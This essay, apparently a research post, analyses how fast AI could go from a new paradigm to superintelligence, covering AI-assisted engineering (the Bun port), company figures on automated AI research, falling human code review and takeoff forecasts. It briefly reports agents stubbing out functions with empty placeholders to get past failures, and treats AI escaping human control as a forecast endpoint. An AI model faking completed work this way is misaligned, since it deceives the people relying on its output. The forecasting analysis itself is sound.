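Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tested them on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth corrected the mistakes. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They added almost 800,000 lines on 4 May alone, according to his log of changes, but at first none of the translated program worked. Most of the time until 14 May was spent fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then getting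 failing tests to pass. Making the code work therefore took far longer than writing it, even though AI did nearly all of both.

A port like this is about the most favourable case there is. The old program already defined what the new one should do in every situation, so hardly any planning remained. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million checks on each operating system. The tests were written in a third language, so they also worked on the Rust version. When some agents replaced functions with empty placeholders instead of fixing them, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. The tests would have exposed any that remained in tested code.

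Nineteen known faults still got through. In one, a line that checked a condition also did something the feature needed. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the released version, so the feature worked during development and failed after release.

The first team to implement a new learning algorithm would have no old program to copy and no test suite. But once they had a slow, working version, adapting it to fast chips would be similar to porting Bun, because they could check the fast version against the slow one. A good part of the three to six years that Byrnes allowed for tools in 2021 is this kind of work. AI may therefore shorten that part considerably while helping less with the first implementation.

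### AI research inside the companies

The most direct evidence about whether AI speeds up AI development comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research, but both companies sell the systems in question.

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise. The model is given a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, and that real training runs have not become 52 times faster. Like the Bun port, the exercise has a fixed goal and an automatic check for success.

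In another experiment, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom and asked them how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

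Choosing a direction is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models, including Mythos Preview, what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore often improve on a poor decision but seldom matched a good one.

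In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's work on such estimates.

In September Anthropic also published an index of how much of its research Claude "leads". The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate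 AI-generated work.

The 26% measures a share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If those tasks would otherwise take 26% of researchers' time, and supervision took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. The tasks on which Claude only collaborates would add to this speedup, and time spent on supervision would reduce it.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI cautions that overall progress will probably be slower than its measurements of coding and experiments suggest.

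OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure measures effort, so a day spent on a failed attempt raises it as much as a day spent on a successful one. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

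Newer figures from November show that AI agents' success depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. That software is a large part of what engineers would have to write for an unfamiliar kind of AI.

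### What still limits the pace

Anthropic names human code review as a new bottleneck. Companies can avoid it by letting machines do more of the reviewing, and many seem to be moving in that direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot fully explain why it is low.

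Automated review also misses many bugs. Anthropic checked past changes to its code and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service. That is useful, because human engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two thirds would still have reached customers. The risk is greater for a new learning algorithm, because many faults in training code raise no error.

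Experiments that need a lot of computing power are a firmer limit. Byrnes's 140-day training run would take 140 days however quickly an agent wrote the code for it. If a three-year engineering stage includes two such runs, they take 280 days and leave 815 for everything else. Making everything else 2.5 times faster cuts the total to 606 days, or about 20 months. Even if everything else took no time, the two runs would still take more than nine months.

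Agents also use computing power. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who worked with coding agents was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Monitoring agents can add about a fifth to the computing power they use, according to Irtafax. But agents can also make training programs more efficient, as they do in Anthropic's exercise, so the same chips can run more experiments.

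Somebody also has to decide what to build. In OpenAI's data, agents seldom do high-level planning, and Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

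This argument is stronger for premise 2 than for premise 1. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs an undiscovered learning algorithm, finding it is the sort of work that agents do worst. But engineering delay begins only after someone has specified the algorithm. By then they have made the largest decision, and much of the remaining work is the cycle of trying and fixing that Anthropic describes.

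Improvement after the first working version could also feed on itself. If a company's AI researchers become more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, and they can improve the next version sooner. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 efficiency doublings for each doubling of cumulative research allows a rough calculation. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last. If the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency, then 2^1.07 times as many are available to do it, so the time needed changes by a factor of

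2 ÷ 2^1.07 = 0.95

Each doubling would then take 5% less time than the one before, so progress would slowly accelerate. With the 0.83 estimated for computer chess, each doubling would take about 12% longer than the one before. Tadepalli's margin of error ranges from 46% longer to 65% shorter, so the evidence doesn't show whether such a loop would speed up or slow down.

The calculation also assumes that AI researchers are the only thing the work needs. If every round includes a fixed-length training run, or a week for people to decide whether to trust the results, the rounds can't become shorter than that, however many AI researchers the chips can run.

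## Whether the delay falls before or during takeoff

However much AI agents speed up the engineering, some delay will remain, and it may fall before or after the relevance threshold. Let a be the number of years from the theory to the threshold, when people can plainly see where the research leads, and w the length of the takeoff window that follows. (In the earlier example with invented dates, these were B and A.) The total delay is then

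D = a + w

If D is five years, w could be six months, after four and a half years of work that few people noticed, or four years, after only one year of such work. Premise 1 affects when the five years start, and premises 2 to 4 are reasons to expect D to be long. All four premises could be true in either case. Only premise 4a, which places the slow improvement after the threshold, makes w long.

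Overruns add to the warning only in proportion to w. If every stage takes 55% longer than planned, which was the average schedule overrun in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample of IT projects, D grows from 5 years to 7.75. A four-year window grows to more than six years, but a six-month window grows to about nine months. With the shorter window, the public gets about three more months' notice even though the total delay grows by nearly three years.

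### Why a new method might go unnoticed

In his 2024 reply to Dileep George, Byrnes argues that most of the delay will come before the threshold. George had suggested that AI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems and adapt. George had also compared language models to airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose approach was much worse than the established one before overtaking it.

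Byrnes likes the comparison but thinks it counts against George's optimism. George believes he is laying the foundations of human-level AI, yet only a tiny fraction of researchers follow his work, and politicians and the public ignore it. Byrnes is fairly sure that George's algorithms hold the record on a benchmark or two, but even that has attracted little attention. He expects people to take notice only when a new method uses language much better than language models do, or controls robots much better than anything else. He thinks that by then researchers will have had nearly all the necessary insights and written nearly all the software, leaving perhaps a couple of years, and possibly no time at all.

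*Foom & Doom 1* adds a reason why so little work would remain. Language models acquire useful abilities early because they imitate human text. Brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in chess. To pass the threshold, it would have to use language and also do intellectual work that language models can't. Byrnes cannot think of an obstacle that would keep it from superintelligence but not from the threshold. Once it passed the threshold, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn.

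He guesses that getting from the threshold to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. The upper figures are consistent if about fifteen people do the work. At the lower end, a single training run might pass the threshold and reach superintelligence within the same week.

Two years is enough only if training is quick. Byrnes now expects a run from random settings to adult ability to take a couple of weeks, down from the 140 days he estimated in 2021. He assumes that the system gains experience more than 100 times as fast as a person. At exactly 100 times, eighteen years of experience would take 66 days, and fitting it into two weeks would require about 470 times. If engineers needed ten runs in a row, at 66 days each, the runs would take up most of the two years.

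Byrnes also doubts that the developers would release anything during this period. If the method needs little computing power, they don't have to sell an early version to pay for chips, and their engineers would do better to improve it than to prepare it for customers. Superintelligence might then arrive while the developers are still testing, and outsiders would have less notice than they would.

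### Checking the "millions of person-years"

Byrnes contrasts his 0 to 30 person-years with the "millions" he attributes to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) instead estimates how many years human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next if their number and computing power stayed fixed. Its median is four years to get from an AI that surpasses the best human coders to one that surpasses the best AI researchers, setting aside a 15% chance that the first such coder already surpasses those researchers. It gives 19 years for the next step, to an AI researcher vastly better than any human, and 95 years for the last step, to superintelligence.

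The medians for these stages sum to about 118 years, though the sum of medians isn't necessarily the median of the total. A company with 1,000 researchers, a number chosen for illustration, would do 118,000 person-years of work in that time.

The total reaches millions only if it includes the work that AI does. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as a system that lets a company run 30 agents for each of its human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company with 1,000 researchers would then get 30 × 30 × 1,000 = 900,000 years of coding work every year. Takeoff lasts about a year in their median forecast, and the later systems are more capable, so "millions" is a reasonable total, though it appears to be Byrnes's own conversion. The disagreement is large either way, since even 118,000 person-years is almost 4,000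 times his upper figure.

The two forecasts are close in calendar time because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to do the extra work very quickly. But their year starts when the superhuman coder arrives, long after the public has begun using language models. They wrote before the AI Futures Project released its December 2025 model, which predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier model did.

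### Where each forecast starts and stops counting

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff, uses different endpoints. He estimates the time from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expects this to take about three years, with superhuman AI following within another year.

| Forecast | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
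|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's reply to George | New algorithms beat all other AI and cause problems obvious to everyone | AI could escape human control for good | About 2 years, possibly 0 |
| *Foom & Doom 1* | New algorithms are clearly relevant to human-level AI | Superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes if fast, decades or more if slow |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
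| Davidson | AI can do 20% of jobs | AI can do all jobs | About 3 years |

Byrnes's two windows have similar lengths but cover different events. An AI method would probably be clearly relevant before it caused problems everybody could see, and a system might be able to escape before it was superintelligent. The window in his 2024 reply therefore probably fits inside the one in his 2025 post. If so, the 2025 forecast is more extreme, because it expects more progress in no more time.

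Bostrom's takeoff window starts later than either of Byrnes's if early systems are impressive but fall short of human-level AI. So someone could expect takeoff in Bostrom's sense to last a few days and still expect the public to have years of warning.

### Whether a worse version comes first

Paul Christiano is the best-known advocate of a longer window. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very intelligent AI first. He argues that this version would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the very intelligent AI would.

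He also made a testable prediction, which Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so the change would be obvious. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

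Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long predicted a fast takeoff, accepted in a 2021 debate with Christiano that less capable systems would come first, but denied that their effects would be nearly as large as those of later systems. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution did not select apes for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities at every step.

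This is a good answer when nothing else does the job. If a better product already exists, developers can work just as hard on making theirs useful and still fail to sell it. Early aircraft were useful for some purposes long before they could cross the Atlantic, but passengers making that crossing still travelled by ocean liner.

In a comment on Byrnes's 2025 post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that developers might get past this difficulty by combining an early version of a new paradigm with language models, so that it improved products people already used. Byrnes replies that imitation would hold a brain-like system back. For example, if Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say, she would understand less than if she stopped to ask what he meant. Greenblatt answers that developers only need some way to use human data to get more out of an early version,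 even if the brain has no such mechanism.

Greenblatt is more persuasive here. A company that already owns a strong language model has strong reason to try such a combination, and the combination doesn't have to be the best long-term design to make the new method visible. But nobody knows whether the new algorithm would combine well with a language model, because it doesn't exist yet.

Another commenter doubts that the last part would be so small. Evolution improves a brain through small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the human brain might combine about 20 separate innovations. Developers might find a few of them, build an impressive system, and then spend a long time finding the rest. A third commenter objects that people copying a finished design may find the parts in a different order than evolution did. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that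 does nothing until the last piece is in place.

The number 20 is made up, but it illustrates the disagreement. If each innovation takes six months, all 20 take ten years. In that case, w is six years if the system becomes impressive after the eighth innovation, but only six months if it becomes impressive after the nineteenth. Byrnes expects the second case because the new system has to outdo language models before anyone cares. As language models improve, a new method must get further along before it stands out, which shortens w.

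The gap between Greenblatt and Byrnes is smaller than their tone suggests. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, depending on what is counted, and gives some weight to a decade. He sees only about a 3% chance that a small team's system will go from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks on fewer than 32 H100 chips or their equivalent. That scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's range of 0 to 2 years, so the 3% doesn't mean Greenblatt rejects most of that range.

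### What could slow progress after the threshold

Byrnes asks his opponents to name the bottleneck that would keep takeoff slow. He can't think of one that would let a new paradigm do impressive things that are clearly on the way to human-level AI, yet keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

Language models show that such a bottleneck can exist. They have impressed people since at least 2022, thousands of researchers have worked on them, and they are still not superintelligent. But Byrnes expects brain-like AI to depend much less on data and computing power, so his demand concerns only that kind of system, and he has to guess how it would behave.

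Unreliability has clearly slowed language models. Suppose a project has 200 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it completes the project about 13% of the time. Such a system can impress people with single steps for years while failing at long projects. Byrnes could reply that people also make mistakes but notice and correct them, and that a brain-like system would have to do the same before it could outperform language models at serious work. The need for reliability would then delay the start of takeoff without making takeoff longer. Reliability could still be the bottleneck during takeoff if the new system were excellent at short tasks, such as designing molecules, but poor at projects lasting months.

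Greenblatt's own candidate for the cause of delay is computing power. He expects that, to match top experts, an early version would need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning, and he thinks developers would take a while to remove that inefficiency. At the rates economists and forecasters have estimated for language models, a 1,000-fold saving would take about three years if efficiency improves tenfold a year and a little over six if it improves threefold.

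Spare chips would shorten this. If the first impressive version ran on 1,000 chips and its developers could get 100,000, they could make up a factor of 100 without improving the algorithm. The remaining factor of ten would take one to two years at the same rates. If the first version already needed all 100,000 chips, they would have to wait for better algorithms or for more chips to be made.

Go gives a rough idea of how much more computing a system might need to go from a skilled person's level to far above the best. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best player, using less than three times as much computing. Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that in a fair comparison, with a suitable program for each amount of computing,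 the climb from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times as much. A company with a large reserve of chips could supply much of that increase at once.

Computing power counts as a rate-limiter if the first impressive system already strains the largest clusters. Greenblatt thinks it would, because companies can try an inefficient version on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on one gaming chip. Byrnes expects training to take about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10²² operations. A hundred H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would finish that in under six days, so by his figures the world already has far more chips than the developers need.

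Experiments could also be the bottleneck, but only if engineers must run them one after another at full size. Suppose ten innovations are still missing at the threshold and each takes five full training runs. The fifty runs would take almost two years at two weeks each, which is at the top of Byrnes's range, or 19 years at 140 days each. Engineers could shorten either time by testing ideas on small systems or several at once.

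Another reason Byrnes expects fewer experiments is that neuroscientists have published perhaps 100,000 papers on details of the brain. He thinks that once engineers understand the brain's main algorithm, they could quickly use those papers to fill in whatever is missing. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. Engineers could learn from the papers which mechanisms to try, but they would still have to make a mechanism described in neurons work in software, and the experience with the worm suggests that published measurements may omit what they need.

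Under plausible conditions, either computing power or the need to run experiments in sequence would therefore be the kind of bottleneck that Byrnes rightly says a slow takeoff needs. He has not shown that a new paradigm would lack one.

### Language models were debugged in public

To apply the formula to language models, we can start the count at the Transformer, in June 2017. If the threshold was ChatGPT, in November 2022, a was nearly five and a half years, and w has lasted about four years so far. If GPT-3 had already made the direction clear in May 2020, a was just under three years, and w has lasted more than six. Either way, a large part of the delay has fallen inside the window.

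During those years the public could watch developers fix one fault after another, such as agents that got stuck repeating steps and the server bugs that Anthropic described. Some progress stayed private for a time, such as OpenAI's work on reasoning models.

Developers released flawed language models partly because people would pay for them, and the developers needed the money for chips. In 2022, a chatbot that wrote fluent answers on any subject was useful even if it often got facts wrong, because it had little competition. If a new paradigm produced a chatbot that wrote only as well as those early ones, it would attract few customers today.

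Byrnes acknowledges that an early version might make money in robotics, where language models have less of a lead. Investors may also notice a new method before it works. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, was reportedly worth $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a product. That weakens the claim that new approaches get no attention until they beat existing AI. But the company has kept its methods largely secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is making progress.

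A new paradigm could therefore follow a path between the two. If developers combined it with language models, much of its debugging would happen in public. If a small group developed it alone, the same faults might delay it just as long without anyone outside the group knowing.

### Whether a new paradigm would start where language models stop

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to expect a long delay. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years can be expected to last about T more. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the rule gives the chance of another within t years as

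t ÷ (T + t)

The Transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance (3 ÷ 12) within three. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has about a 25% chance of arriving within five years.

The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough is used for comparison. Alexander expects human-level AI to keep deep learning and replace something more recent, while Byrnes expects a learning algorithm that differs from today's at a deeper level. If the right comparison were the multilayer networks that Alexander dates to 1967, Lindy's law would put the 25% point about twenty years away. The law is also a weak basis for a forecast. Alexander thinks breakthroughs should come sooner than it predicts because there are now many more researchers.

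As for the engineering, Alexander says that companies spent most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. He says they have now built the data centres, so a leading company could quickly give a new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. This is only partly right. GPT-3 appeared 35 months after the Transformer, and ChatGPT took another 30. OpenAI spent part of those 30 months training the model to answer people, a problem that more chips would not have solved.

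His last point concerns w more directly. He argues that companies have no reason to bet on anything else as long as language models keep improving with scale. If the models stop improving, the companies will spend a few months trying the available alternatives and find one that works, and progress will continue "from wherever it left off". On this account, the new paradigm starts at about the level of the best language models and improves at about the same rate. People would see a short pause in a familiar trend, and their warning would date from the rise of language models.

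In Byrnes's scenario, a new method performs worse than language models for years and then quickly overtakes them. Alexander's scenario instead requires an alternative that already works well enough for a company to recognise it and scale it up within months. That description fits a modification of today's networks better than an algorithm nobody has found.

Some of Alexander's readers raised a similar doubt about systems that keep learning on the job, which today's models don't do in the way people can. One imagined a system that learned 100 times more slowly than a person. An employer might have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and would give up. The reader concluded that such systems will be useful only once they learn nearly as efficiently as people, which would make their arrival sudden. Another reader thought they would disrupt work well before that point.

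A system that learns slowly can still be worth training if it can be copied. A thousand ten-minute demonstrations take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's working time. That is too much for an office with one task to hand over, but very little for a company that can train the system once and sell copies to every office with the same task. Slow-learning systems could therefore be widely used in common jobs and still be useless where every case is different.

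### How much warning people would get

If today's language models lead to human-level AI, the warning period has already begun. Each further year of engineering delay then adds a year of warning, and outsiders can judge progress from the systems they use. If human-level AI instead comes from combining language models with a new method, people will probably get somewhat less warning of the final stage, but they will still see the early versions.

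If Byrnes is right, people would have zero to two years from the first clear sign, and less if the developers kept quiet. He thinks tens of thousands of groups or individuals could afford the training once the method was known, so governments could not rely on watching large data centres. The developers might choose to slow down, but he expects that to add months at best.

People can still use the time before the threshold if they prepare without waiting for a warning. Byrnes studies the brain for this reason, hoping to learn how to control human-level AI systems before they exist. Such preparation is difficult because people cannot test the system they are preparing for, and they have to persuade others that an obscure line of research deserves the effort.

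*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early, gradual takeoff might be safest. In the formula, a world with a = 1 and w = 4 might be safer than one with a = 7.5 and w = 0.5, even though superintelligence comes three years sooner in the first. People in the first world would have four years to study systems like the ones they were worried about. People in the second would have eight years in total, but would have to use nearly all of them before most of the public had any reason to act.
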